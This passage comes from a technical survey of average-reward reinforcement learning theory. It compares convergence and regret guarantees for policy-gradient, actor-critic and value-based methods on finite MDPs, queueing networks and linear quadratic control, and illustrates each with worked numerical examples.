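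This second method is hard to analyse for average cost because the estimated second derivatives can be far from the true ones even when the gradient estimate is nearly unbiased. Ganesh and colleagues therefore construct a substitute objective whose gradient is the expected value of their estimator. The estimated second derivatives are unbiased for the substitute, which differs from the true objective by an amount that shrinks like T^(−4), apart from logarithms and the distance the parameters have moved.

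### What the parameterised bounds assume

The policy may be unable to represent the best choice in every state. The bounds include this error as ε_bias, the mean squared error left when a weighted sum of the scores is fitted to the advantages Q(s,a) − h(s) in the states the best policy visits. Regret can still grow by √ε_bias per step. For a table of softmax weights ε_bias is zero, and Bai and colleagues cite work showing that it is small for rich neural networks.

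A stronger assumption is that all eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix stay above a fixed positive number μ. This matrix is the average of the score times its own transpose over the states and actions the policy visits, and the assumption ensures that every change of parameters has a noticeable effect on the actions. Gaussian policies can satisfy it, but it is hard to satisfy with softmax policies. If the machine's repair probability is b = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the Fisher matrix is the number d(B)b(1 − b). It equals 0.05 at b = 0.3 and 0.0009 at b = 0.99, and it goes to zero as the policy approaches always repairing, which is the best policy. Limiting w keeps μ positive, but the √T bound contains 1/μ², which is more than a million if b is allowed to reach 0.99.

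PPGAE and both algorithms of Ganesh and colleagues also need the mixing time and the hitting time as inputs, and all three require an ergodic problem.

### Actor-critic methods without the mixing time

Patel and colleagues used multi-level blocks, which remove the need to know the mixing time, to prove that the average gap shrinks like T^(−1/4). *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* improves this rate to T^(−1/2) with a natural gradient. In each epoch, the algorithm trains the critic on one set of multi-level blocks. It then uses a second set to find the weights ω whose product with the score best matches the estimated advantages, and moves the policy along ω.

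On the original machine with parameter w, the scores of repairing and waiting at b = 0.3 are 0.7 and −0.3, and their advantages are −1.75 and 0.75. Multiplying the scores by ω = −2.5 gives the advantages exactly, so the fit has no error. The share of time the machine spends broken cancels out, as it does in mirror descent.

The faster rate comes mostly from a more careful proof. Suppose the critic's estimate is too high by 0.5 in half of the epochs and too low by 0.5 in the other half. Earlier proofs counted this as an error of 0.5. The new proof separates the bias (the error of the expected estimate), which is zero here, from the noise, which mostly cancels over many updates and enters the bound only through its square. This makes multi-level blocks useful, since their estimates have little bias but a lot of noise.

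Li and colleagues average out the critic's errors over many small actor steps, so each critic call only has to control its bias. Arda and Eryilmaz also use a single run that continues from one policy to the next, but their actor takes few, large steps to get a linear rate, so the averaging has to happen inside the critic.

The 1/√T result doesn't depend on the number of states or on the hitting time, which makes it suitable for large problems. But it bounds only the first sum in the regret formula, the gap between the policies' long-run averages, and leaves out the regret that comes from starting each policy in the state where the previous one ended.

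### Transient states and periodic chains

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, extended the √T regret bound to unichain problems, where a policy's chain can have transient states and can be periodic. The mixing time can then be infinite, so they use two other quantities. C_hit is the largest expected time to reach the recurrent class from any state, and C_tar is the expected time to get from a state in that class to a state drawn from d. C_tar equals κ − 1, Kemeny's constant without the return, calculated for the recurrent class alone. Each is the largest value over all the policies the learner can represent.

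If the operator of the original machine may choose any repair probability from 0 to 1, C_hit is 10, because a machine that nobody repairs takes 10 steps on average to break for good. C_tar is also 10, because of repair probabilities close to 0. The measure 1/d(s) used by Bai and colleagues is infinite here.

Their algorithm, NAC-B, handles periodicity by averaging over large batches of consecutive steps. The part on the overhaul schedule is in a known state at every step, so its distribution always has total variation distance 0.8 from d. But the average of its distributions over t steps is within 1.2/t of d, because a full cycle visits each state once and only an incomplete last cycle adds error. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that this distance for the average shrinks like 1/t for every chain with one recurrent class. This is much slower than the geometric rate of a mixing chain, but fast enough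 for a √T bound.

Transient states are a problem for the critic because they have d(s) = 0 and so contribute nothing in the formula for the pull on the error. If the operator never repairs the machine, the run never returns to W after the first breakdown, and v(W) keeps the error it had then. Which states are transient can also change with the policy. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that the run quickly enters the recurrent class of each new policy. After that, it behaves like a run that started there, so the rest of their analysis can ignore the transient states.

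The price is a dependence on Kemeny's constant, which makes the bound very loose for large systems such as the 100 independent machines.

### Policies that can get stuck

In weakly communicating problems such as the two production lines, some policies have several recurrent classes. Bai and colleagues explain that their approach doesn't extend to these problems because the state distribution may not approach a limit at a geometric rate. Without that rate, the mixing time no longer bounds the relative values, and nobody knows how to make the bias of the gradient estimate vanish.

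Adding a discount factor γ is one way around this. Wei and colleagues run a form of Q-learning with a horizon of H = 1/(1−γ). Discounting changes the objective by an amount proportional to 1/H at every step, and learning the discounted values adds regret of about √(HT). Setting H to about T^(1/3) balances the two and gives regret of order T^(2/3) for weakly communicating problems, provided the algorithm has an upper bound on the spread of the best policy's relative values. Ganesh and Aggarwal argue that discounting works badly for policy gradients, because their discounted guarantees deteriorate too fast as γ approaches 1 and usually require a simulator to restart the system.

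Lee and Ryu extend the analysis to multichain problems. Their clipped mirror descent gives every action in every state a probability of at least α. The update is the same as in the previous section, except that in transient states it compares actions by the average cost they lead to, as in the multichain gradient theorem. Clipping keeps the mismatch between policies finite, so the earlier proofs still apply. The gap to the best clipped policy falls like 1/k with constant step sizes and geometrically with growing ones.

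A smaller α brings the best clipped policy closer to the optimum but increases the mismatch constant. In the Toll Collector test problem, the best clipped policy falls short of the optimum by 2α/(1+α), while the mismatch constant is about 2/(3α). With α = 0.1 the shortfall is 0.18 and the constant is 6.4. With α = 0.001 these become 0.002 and 666. The guarantee also holds only relative to policies that give every action a positive probability, which excludes the best policy in the trap example.

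Without a model, Lee and Ryu's method needs a simulator. To test whether a state is recurrent, it first starts a run there, lets the run settle in a class, lists all the states visited after that, and checks whether the starting state is among them. It then simulates further runs from every state and action. Reaching a gap of ε takes a number of simulated transitions proportional to ε⁻⁶ with growing steps and ε⁻¹³ with constant steps, apart from constants that depend on α.

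### Independent samples from repeated visits

A learner that only has to output a good policy at the end can avoid many of these problems. A sample guarantee bounds the number of steps the learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring the costs along the way. Lee and colleagues prove such guarantees for one run in a weakly communicating problem. Their run follows a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action, and the policy being improved isn't used to choose actions during the run.

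The run first has to leave the transient states and then visit all the recurrent ones. Lee and colleagues call the largest expected time to leave the transient states the hitting time (not the 1/d(s) that Bai and colleagues call by the same name). The covering time, t_cov, is the expected time to then visit every recurrent state, from the worst starting state. A run of e · t_cov steps misses some recurrent state with probability at most 1/e, wherever it starts, so ln(1/δ) such runs in a row miss one with probability at most δ.

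On the two production lines, if the behaviour policy switches lines with probability 1/2, the covering time is 3 steps, and 45 steps are enough to see both lines with 99 percent probability. If the policy switches with probability 0.0001, the same guarantee takes about 136,000 steps. The learner has to know the covering time to use this rule, because it can't work it out from a run that has never left line X.

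The learner then needs to estimate the expected relative value of the next state for each state and action. Every time the run returns to the same state and takes the same action, the next state is drawn independently from the same distribution. The learner therefore doesn't have to wait for the chain to mix between samples, even though neighbouring steps depend on each other. Lee and colleagues fix the number of samples for each state-action pair in advance, because the number of visits in a fixed stretch of the run depends on what happened after earlier visits.

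Their value-based algorithm, SAVIC, uses these samples in a modified form of value iteration. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly replaces each Q by the cost plus the best expected Q at the next state, and in periodic problems it can oscillate forever. On the overhaul schedule, each round adds a cost of 3 to the value of one of the five states and 0 to the others. In round k, SAVIC mixes the new values with the starting values Q⁰, giving Q⁰ a weight of 2/(k+2). This damps the oscillation, and with exact expectations the remaining error is at most 4/(k+1) times the spread of Q* − Q⁰, where Q* contains the best policy's relative values. Starting from zero on the overhaul problem, 111 rounds bring the error below 0.1.

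SAVIC saves samples by estimating only how much the expectation has changed since the last round. The changes get smaller, so later rounds need fewer samples for the same accuracy. The total number of steps is proportional to ε⁻². At the end, the algorithm gives every action a small probability so that the policy reaches the good states from any starting state.

The policy-based version uses clipped mirror descent and estimates each new policy's relative values with a similar method. Lee and colleagues give its sample count as ε⁻⁴ with growing steps and ε⁻⁹ with constant ones. These exponents leave out the dependence on α, which must shrink in proportion to ε. On the two production lines, the mismatch, the largest relative value and the time to reach a typical state all grow like 1/α. Substituting them into the bound for growing steps gives about ε⁻¹⁵. The growing steps also require the mismatch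 constant as an input.

These algorithms find a policy efficiently, but the run incurs the behaviour policy's average cost throughout. On the production lines, that cost is 0.5 per step however long the run lasts, so the regret grows linearly.

A variant called SAVIC+ needs no prior knowledge in a communicating problem, where some policy leads from any state to any other. It collects samples until every state and action has enough, and doubles the number of rounds until the measured error is small. A policy that tries every action has no transient states, so the states not yet seen can be identified.

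### Choosing where to collect data

The number of steps SAVIC+ needs depends on how rarely the behaviour policy visits its least-visited state-action pair. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (Wang, 2026) lets the learner choose which pairs to visit. In an exploration phase, the learner plans its route to earn an artificial reward of 1/(n + 1) for a pair it has already visited n times, which steers it to rarely visited pairs. The proportions of visits in this phase determine how many samples it collects from each pair. The learner uses the samples to compute a bound on the performance of its chosen policy and a bound on the best possible performance, and stops when the two are within ε of each other.

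The quotas are proportional to visit frequencies because equal quotas can waste steps. In Wang's example, the chain spends a share p/(1+p) of its time in one of two states. Equal quotas require (1+p)/(2p) steps per sample, or 50.5 if p = 0.01. Proportional quotas require 1 step per sample and give the same statistical coverage by Wang's measure.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps is at most of order

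D Σᵢ min(nᵢ, D) + SA(B + 1)/ε² + SAD/ε

where nᵢ is the number of possible next states for pair i, and B is the spread of the best policy's relative values, which is at most D. The learner needs to know the table of costs but not D, B or any mixing time. Wang also proves that, for small enough ε, no method can do better in the worst case than SAD/ε² up to logarithms, even with a simulator. For problems in which every action has at most two possible next states, the match holds for every ε up to 1/32. In the worst case, then, a single run is no harder than a simulator once the required accuracy is high enough.

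| Method | Problems | Bound | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Ergodic | Regret T^(3/4) | Mixing and hitting times |
| Ganesh and colleagues, extrapolation | Ergodic | Regret T^(3/5) | Mixing and hitting times |
| Ganesh and colleagues, second derivatives | Ergodic | Regret √T | Mixing and hitting times |
| *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis* | Ergodic | Average gap 1/√T | Features for the critic |
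| Ganesh and Aggarwal | Unichain | Regret √T | Features for the critic |
| Wei and colleagues, Q-learning | Weakly communicating | Regret T^(2/3) | Table; bound on the spread of relative values |
| Lee and Ryu | Multichain | ε⁻⁶ samples, against policies that try every action | Table; simulator; mismatch constant |
| Lee and colleagues, policy-based | Weakly communicating | ε⁻⁴ steps, plus the dependence on α | Table; hitting and covering times; mismatch constant |
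| Lee and colleagues, SAVIC | Weakly communicating | ε⁻² steps | Table; hitting and covering times |
| Wang | Communicating | ε⁻² steps | Table; known costs |

The corridor from the previous section shows how much the choice of data matters. Its diameter is 11.1 steps, and for a gap of 0.1, Wang's three terms add up to about 24,000 steps before constants and logarithms. Mirror descent's guarantee on the same corridor contains the mismatch of 387 million. A policy gradient learner on one run collects data only where its current policy takes it.

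## Unbounded states: queues and linear control

With finitely many states, every policy has a finite average cost. A queue has no maximum length, so a bad policy can let it grow forever. The average cost is then infinite, and there is no stationary distribution, relative value or gradient. A learner on such a system has to keep its policy stable, meaning that the chain has a stationary distribution. The guarantees in this section also require the average cost under that distribution to be finite.

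### A queue close to its limit

Suppose we observe a server whenever a request arrives or the server completes one. The next event is an arrival with probability p and a completion with probability q = 1 − p. A completion at an empty queue changes nothing. The cost of a step is x, the number of requests in the system.

In the long run, the queue must grow from x to x + 1 as often as it shrinks back, so p·d(x) = q·d(x + 1). If p is below q, the shares d(x) fall by the factor p/q with each extra request, and their mean is

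ρ = p/(q − p)

The average queue length is 4.5 at p = 0.45 and 24.5 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.55 the queue grows by about 0.1 requests per step and reaches about 1,000 requests after 10,000 steps. At p = 0.5 it keeps returning to empty, but the expected time between returns is infinite and the expected length grows like the square root of the number of steps. The average cost is infinite at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.55.

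For a stable queue, the Poisson equation with h(0) = 0 has the solution

h(x) = x(x + 1)/(2(q − p))

For x ≥ 1, p·h(x + 1) + q·h(x − 1) − h(x) equals ρ − x, as the equation requires. A queue of length x takes x/(q − p) steps on average to empty, and its average length over that time is about x/2, so the relative value grows roughly as x². At p = 0.45, ten waiting requests have a relative value of 550 and a hundred have 50,500. These values have no upper bound, but most of the finite-state proofs rely on one.

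The operator can now choose between a fast server, with p = 0.45, and a slow one, with p = 0.55. A policy that picks the fast server with probability f has p = 0.55 − 0.1f.

| f | p | Average cost | Derivative with respect to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 24.5 | −250 |
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 or more | infinite | none |

The gradient points away from the edge of stability, so exact gradient steps are safe, but a noisy estimate can have the wrong sign. At f = 0.6, one step of 0.1 in the wrong direction makes the queue unstable, and the learner may not detect this for a long time. Distinguishing p = 0.49 from 0.5 by counting arrivals takes about 10,000 steps.

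### Drift conditions

The standard way to prove stability is to find a function of the state that tends to fall whenever it is large. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function, and the requirement that it falls is a drift condition. For the queue, the function x² works. Its expected change in one step is at most

1 − 2(q − p)x

At p = 0.45 this is 1 − 0.2x, which is negative for any queue longer than 5. The condition also bounds the average cost ρ. Since x² can't fall below zero, its expected change can't be negative on average in the long run, so ρ is at most 1/(2(q − p)). The bound is 5 at p = 0.45, where the true value is 4.5, and 25 at p = 0.49, where the true value is 24.5.

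*Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dai and Gluzman, 2020) uses a stronger condition. From any state x outside a finite set, the expected value of a function 𝒱 at the next step must be at most b·𝒱(x), with b below 1. At p = 0.45, the function 1.1ˣ satisfies this with b = 0.995. The expected cost then approaches ρ geometrically, but the initial error can be proportional to 𝒱(x). Convergence therefore takes longer from a long queue, and no single mixing time covers all starting states.

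Kemeny's constant is infinite for this queue, so the bound of Zhang and Ross on a finite policy change is empty. Dai and Gluzman replace it with one that weights states by 𝒱. They multiply the change in the transition matrix by the old policy's fundamental matrix and measure the result by a number D. If D is below 1, the new policy is stable too, and the average cost changes by at most

(predicted change) + (a constant) · D²/(1 − D)

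The predicted change is at most proportional to D, while the penalty shrinks like D². A small enough step in an improving direction therefore lowers the average cost and keeps the queue stable. The bound holds only if the starting policy is stable.

### PPO on processing networks

No one can compute D for a large network, so Dai and Gluzman used PPO. PPO's objective uses the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and moving that ratio more than a set amount from 1 does not increase the objective any further.

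The first test was on the criss-cross network, where jobs of one type visit server 1 and then server 2, while jobs of another type visit only server 1. The policy chooses which type server 1 serves, and the cost is the number of jobs in the network. In five of six load settings, PPO came within 0.5 percent of the optimum. In the sixth, both servers were busy 90 percent of the time, and PPO averaged 16.5 jobs against an optimum of 15.2.

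Adding a discount factor of 0.998 to the estimates of relative values reduced this to 15.4, with about a tenth of the simulated data per update. Dai and Gluzman interpret the discount as giving the system an extra 0.002 probability of jumping to the empty state at every step. This acts like an imaginary reset about every 500 steps, which shortens the sums the learner has to estimate.

They then tested networks with two to seven servers, each 90 percent busy. The table gives the average number of jobs. The robust fluid policy, from earlier work, treats the jobs as a continuous flow.

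| Job classes | First come, first served | Robust fluid policy | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.2 | 15.3 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 71.5 | 24.9 | 23.3 |
| 12 | 114.9 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| 15 | 157.6 | 43.6 | 39.3 |
| 18 | 203.4 | 53.0 | 51.5 |
| 21 | 251.7 | 59.1 | 55.1 |

PPO beat the robust fluid policy on every network, by about 8 percent on average. (The paper's conclusion gives 10 percent.)

A randomly initialised neural network could have been unstable on these larger queueing networks, so Dai and Gluzman first trained it to imitate a policy that gives each class priority with a probability proportional to its queue length. That policy stabilises any queueing network that can be stabilised. Each of the 200 updates used 50 parallel simulations of at least 50,000 steps, or about 500 million steps in total, and the estimator used the known transition probabilities. These results show how good a policy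 PPO can find with a simulator, but not how well PPO would perform while learning on one real network.

### Natural gradient from a stable start

The finite-state proofs of convergence don't apply to queues. Grosof, Maguluri and Srikant (2024), in *Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient for a Family of Infinite-State Queueing MDPs*, note that some of these proofs need a common mixing time and others need a finite distribution mismatch. In queues, the mismatch is often infinite. Suppose fast service is so expensive that the best policy keeps p at 0.49, while the current one keeps it at 0.45. The best policy's long-run share of time at a given queue length, divided by the current policy's share, then grows by 17 percent with each extra request in the queue, without limit.

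Grosof and colleagues prove convergence for the natural policy gradient with exact relative values. Their queueing model has several classes of jobs. At each step the scheduler picks a service option, and a bounded random number of jobs of each class arrive and finish. The scheduler must not idle while there are jobs. The algorithm starts from MaxWeight, a rule that picks the option with the largest sum, over all queues, of queue length times service rate. With queues of 10 and 3, an option that serves the first queue at rate 0.5 scores 5 and is chosen over one that serves the second at rate 0.9, which scores 2.7. MaxWeight is stable whenever the arrival rates are within the system's capacity, but its queues can be much longer than necessary.

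After T updates, the average queue length is within c/√T of the optimum, where the constant c depends on the system. The theorem also covers other problems with infinitely many states under these conditions:

- Only finitely many states have a cost below any given level.
- The cost can't jump arbitrarily far in one step, and it depends mainly on the state rather than the action.
- Under every policy, the chain can get from any low-cost state to any other within a bounded number of steps, with at least some fixed probability.
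- The starting policy's relative values grow at most like the square of the cost.

The policy space includes unstable policies, so the proof has to show that the algorithm never reaches one. It does this by using the relative values hₖ of the current policy as a Lyapunov function for the next. Since an exact update never raises the expected Q in any state, the Poisson equation implies that under the new policy the expected change in hₖ is at most

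ρₖ − c(x)

which is negative in every state that costs more than the current average. All but finitely many states do, so the new policy is stable. If the queue moves from p = 0.49 to p = 0.45, for example, the old relative values change by 22.5 − 5x on average, which is below the limit of 24.5 − x for every x.

The rest of the proof avoids the mismatch by treating each state as a separate online learning problem, as Lazić and colleagues do. It requires the square root of the relative values to have a finite average under the best policy. This holds because relative values grow at most quadratically with queue length, so their square root grows at most linearly, and the average queue length under the best policy is finite. The 1/√T rate is slower than the 1/T and linear rates that Arda and Eryilmaz list for finite problems.

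The step size has to shrink as the queue gets longer. If the operator otherwise always uses the fast server, choosing the slow one for a single step raises the total cost by 2x + 1, where x is the number of requests in the queue. The increase is 21 with 10 requests and 2,001 with 1,000, so a constant step size small enough for the long queue would barely change the policy at the short one.

### Critics that are less accurate for long queues

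Grosof and colleagues assume exact relative values for infinitely many states, so their theorem doesn't cover learning. *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (Murthy, Maguluri and colleagues, 2024) allows an estimated critic whose error can grow with the square of the queue length. After T updates, the average gap to the best policy is at most a constant divided by √T, plus twice the critic's error averaged over the states that the best policy visits. A large error at a queue length of 1,000 adds little to this bound if the best policy almost never lets the queue get that long.

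In return, they require every policy in the class to satisfy the same drift condition. Some systems guarantee this, such as queues where customers leave if they wait too long. In others, the designer can enforce it by mixing in MaxWeight. When the total queue length is |x|, the system follows the learned policy with probability min(1, 1/(λ|x|)) and MaxWeight otherwise. If λ = 0.01, the learned policy has full control up to 100 jobs but makes only 10 percent of the decisions at 1,000. This guarantees stability but gives up some performance when queues are long.

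In simulations of a cloud computing system with finite queues, Murthy and colleagues found that learning converged much faster with step sizes adjusted to the queue length than with a constant step size.

### One run with unstable policies nearby

*Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can't restart, so each batch of data begins where the last one ended. It requires a drift condition only for policies near the best one and allows other policies to be unstable.

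Their gradient estimator needs no critic. It uses the fact that many queueing systems have a stationary distribution of a known form. Suppose the operator of the single queue admits each request with probability a. The long-run share of time with x requests is proportional to (ap/q)ˣ, so its logarithm has the derivative x − ρ with respect to log a. The derivative of the average queue length is therefore

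Σₓ d(x) · x · (x − ρ)

which is the variance of the queue length. At p = 0.45 and a = 1 this is 24.75. The learner can estimate it from the recorded queue lengths without knowing p or q, and without adding up the costs that follow each decision.

If the policy gets close enough to the best one, the updates converge to it with high probability. The probability of failure is of order α²/ℓ, where α is the initial step size and ℓ sets the batch size, and a longer run does not remove it. Comte and colleagues show that a term of nearly this size is unavoidable without further assumptions, because an unlucky batch can push the policy out of the stable region. If rewards are bounded and the batch size suits the run length T, the regret after the policy gets close is of order T^(3/4+ε) for any small ε > 0.

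They compared their method with an actor-critic algorithm on an admission problem, a load-balancing problem and a model from statistical physics, and their method found good policies faster. In an example where some policies are unstable, their method came close to the optimum when it started from a stable policy, while the actor-critic algorithm sometimes produced an unstable one.

### A noisy linear system

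In linear control, the state and the action are numbers or vectors, and an action can push the state too hard as well as too little. Suppose a position x drifts at random, and at each step the controller applies a correction of −kx:

x′ = x − kx + noise

The noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The cost is x² + (kx)², which penalises both distance from zero and effort. In the long run the variance v of x satisfies v = (1 − k)²v + 1, so v = 1/(2k − k²). The average cost is

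ρ(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²)

The average cost is finite only for k between 0 and 2. At k = 0 the position wanders further and further away, and above k = 2 each correction overshoots by more than the original error. At k = 2.1 the error grows by 10 percent per step and is more than 100 times as large after 50 steps, so this instability is far easier to detect than the queue's at p = 0.51. The lowest average cost is 1.618, at k = 0.618.

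The linear quadratic regulator, a basic problem in control theory, has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. If the model is known, standard equations give the best controller. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) examines whether gradient descent on the controller finds it too. The cost is convex in the one-dimensional example but not in general. The paper gives a problem with three state variables in which two controllers have finite costs and the controller halfway between them has an infinite cost.

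Gradient descent still can't stop at a bad controller, because the cost satisfies a form of gradient domination. The one-dimensional case shows why. The relative values are h(x) = Px² plus a constant, and solving the Poisson equation gives P = ρ(k). Up to a constant, an action u in state x has the relative value

x² + u² + P(x + u)²

The best single action is u = −Px/(1 + P). Compared with −kx, it saves E²x²/(1 + P), where E = (1 + P)k − P. By the performance difference lemma, the gap to the best controller is at most the average of this saving under the best controller, for which the variance of x is v* = 1.17. The gradient is 2Ev, so

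ρ(k) − ρ* ≤ v* · (∇ρ)² / (4(1 + P)v²)

The noise keeps v at 1 or more, and P is at least 1.618, so the gap is at most 0.112 · (∇ρ)². A controller with zero gradient is therefore optimal. At k = 1 the gradient is 2, so the bound is 0.45, and the true gap is 0.38.

The ratio of the variances v and v* replaces the distribution mismatch used in finite problems. This ratio is enough because the saving is proportional to x². The mismatch itself is infinite at k = 1, because the best controller allows slightly larger positions and the ratio of the two normal densities grows without limit.

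Fazel and colleagues studied the total cost from a random start, without noise. If the start has variance 1, this total is the same function of k as the average cost per step in the unbroken run, because each shock acts like a new random start and the average cost equals the total cost of correcting one shock. Without either source of randomness, the system would settle at zero and its cost could no longer be used to compare controllers.

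### Step sizes near the edge of stability

Gradient domination alone doesn't guarantee convergence, because no single smoothness constant holds for the cost, which rises to infinity as k approaches 0 or 2. At k = 0.1 the average cost is 5.32 and its gradient is −49. The second derivative there is about 1,000, compared with 6 at the optimum. Any step size above 0.039 moves k from 0.1 past 2 in one update.

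*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains the remedy, which is to consider only controllers whose cost is no higher than that of the starting controller. Starting from k = 0.1, these have k between 0.1 and 1.58. The second derivative is at most about 1,000 in this range, so a step size of 0.001 keeps every update inside it. The gap then shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, but slowly, because this step size is about 160 times smaller than the one that suits the optimum.

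*Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) credits Fazel and colleagues with linear convergence rates for plain gradient descent, the natural gradient and the Gauss–Newton method. In one dimension, the natural gradient divides the gradient by v, and the Gauss–Newton method also divides it by 1 + P. With a step size of ½, the Gauss–Newton method sets k to P/(1 + P), which is policy iteration. Starting from k = 0.1, the next three values of k are 0.842, 0.637 and 0.618.

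### Learning the controller from its own run

All these methods must start from a stable controller. Fazel and colleagues suggest that local search may inherently require one, since an unstable controller has infinite cost and no gradient. Their method for an unknown system also relies on simulated trajectories, which amount to restarts.

In 2019, Zhuoran Yang and colleagues proved that an actor-critic method for the average-cost version converges to the best controller at a linear rate. The problem suits a critic because the relative value of an action is exactly quadratic. In the one-dimensional case it is a weighted sum of x², xu and u², plus a constant, so the critic has only a few weights to learn even though there are infinitely many states. But if the controller always applies exactly −kx, these three quantities are proportional to one another, so the learner has to add random noise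 to its actions to determine their separate weights. Noise of variance 0.1 raises the average cost from 1.62 to 1.88 but doesn't change the best k.

A learner on one run incurs this cost while it learns, so it has to reduce the noise over time. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2011 that a learner that estimates the system's equations can achieve regret of order √T. Asaf Cassel and Tomer Koren obtained the same order in 2021 with a policy gradient method that doesn't estimate the equations.

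*Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie, 2025) reduces the need for exploration by adding a penalty for departing from recorded expert actions. They prove that exact gradient descent on the penalized cost converges at a linear rate and that every controller it produces is stable. The proof requires a sufficiently small step size and a penalty strong enough to outweigh any negative curvature of the average cost.

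The penalty also moves the optimum. Suppose the expert uses k = 1 in the one-dimensional system and the learner minimises ρ(k) + (k − 1)². The minimum is at k = 0.72, where the average cost is 1.648, compared with 1.618 at the optimum without the penalty. The stability guarantee holds only for exact gradients, so a learner that estimates them from its run can still step outside the stable range.
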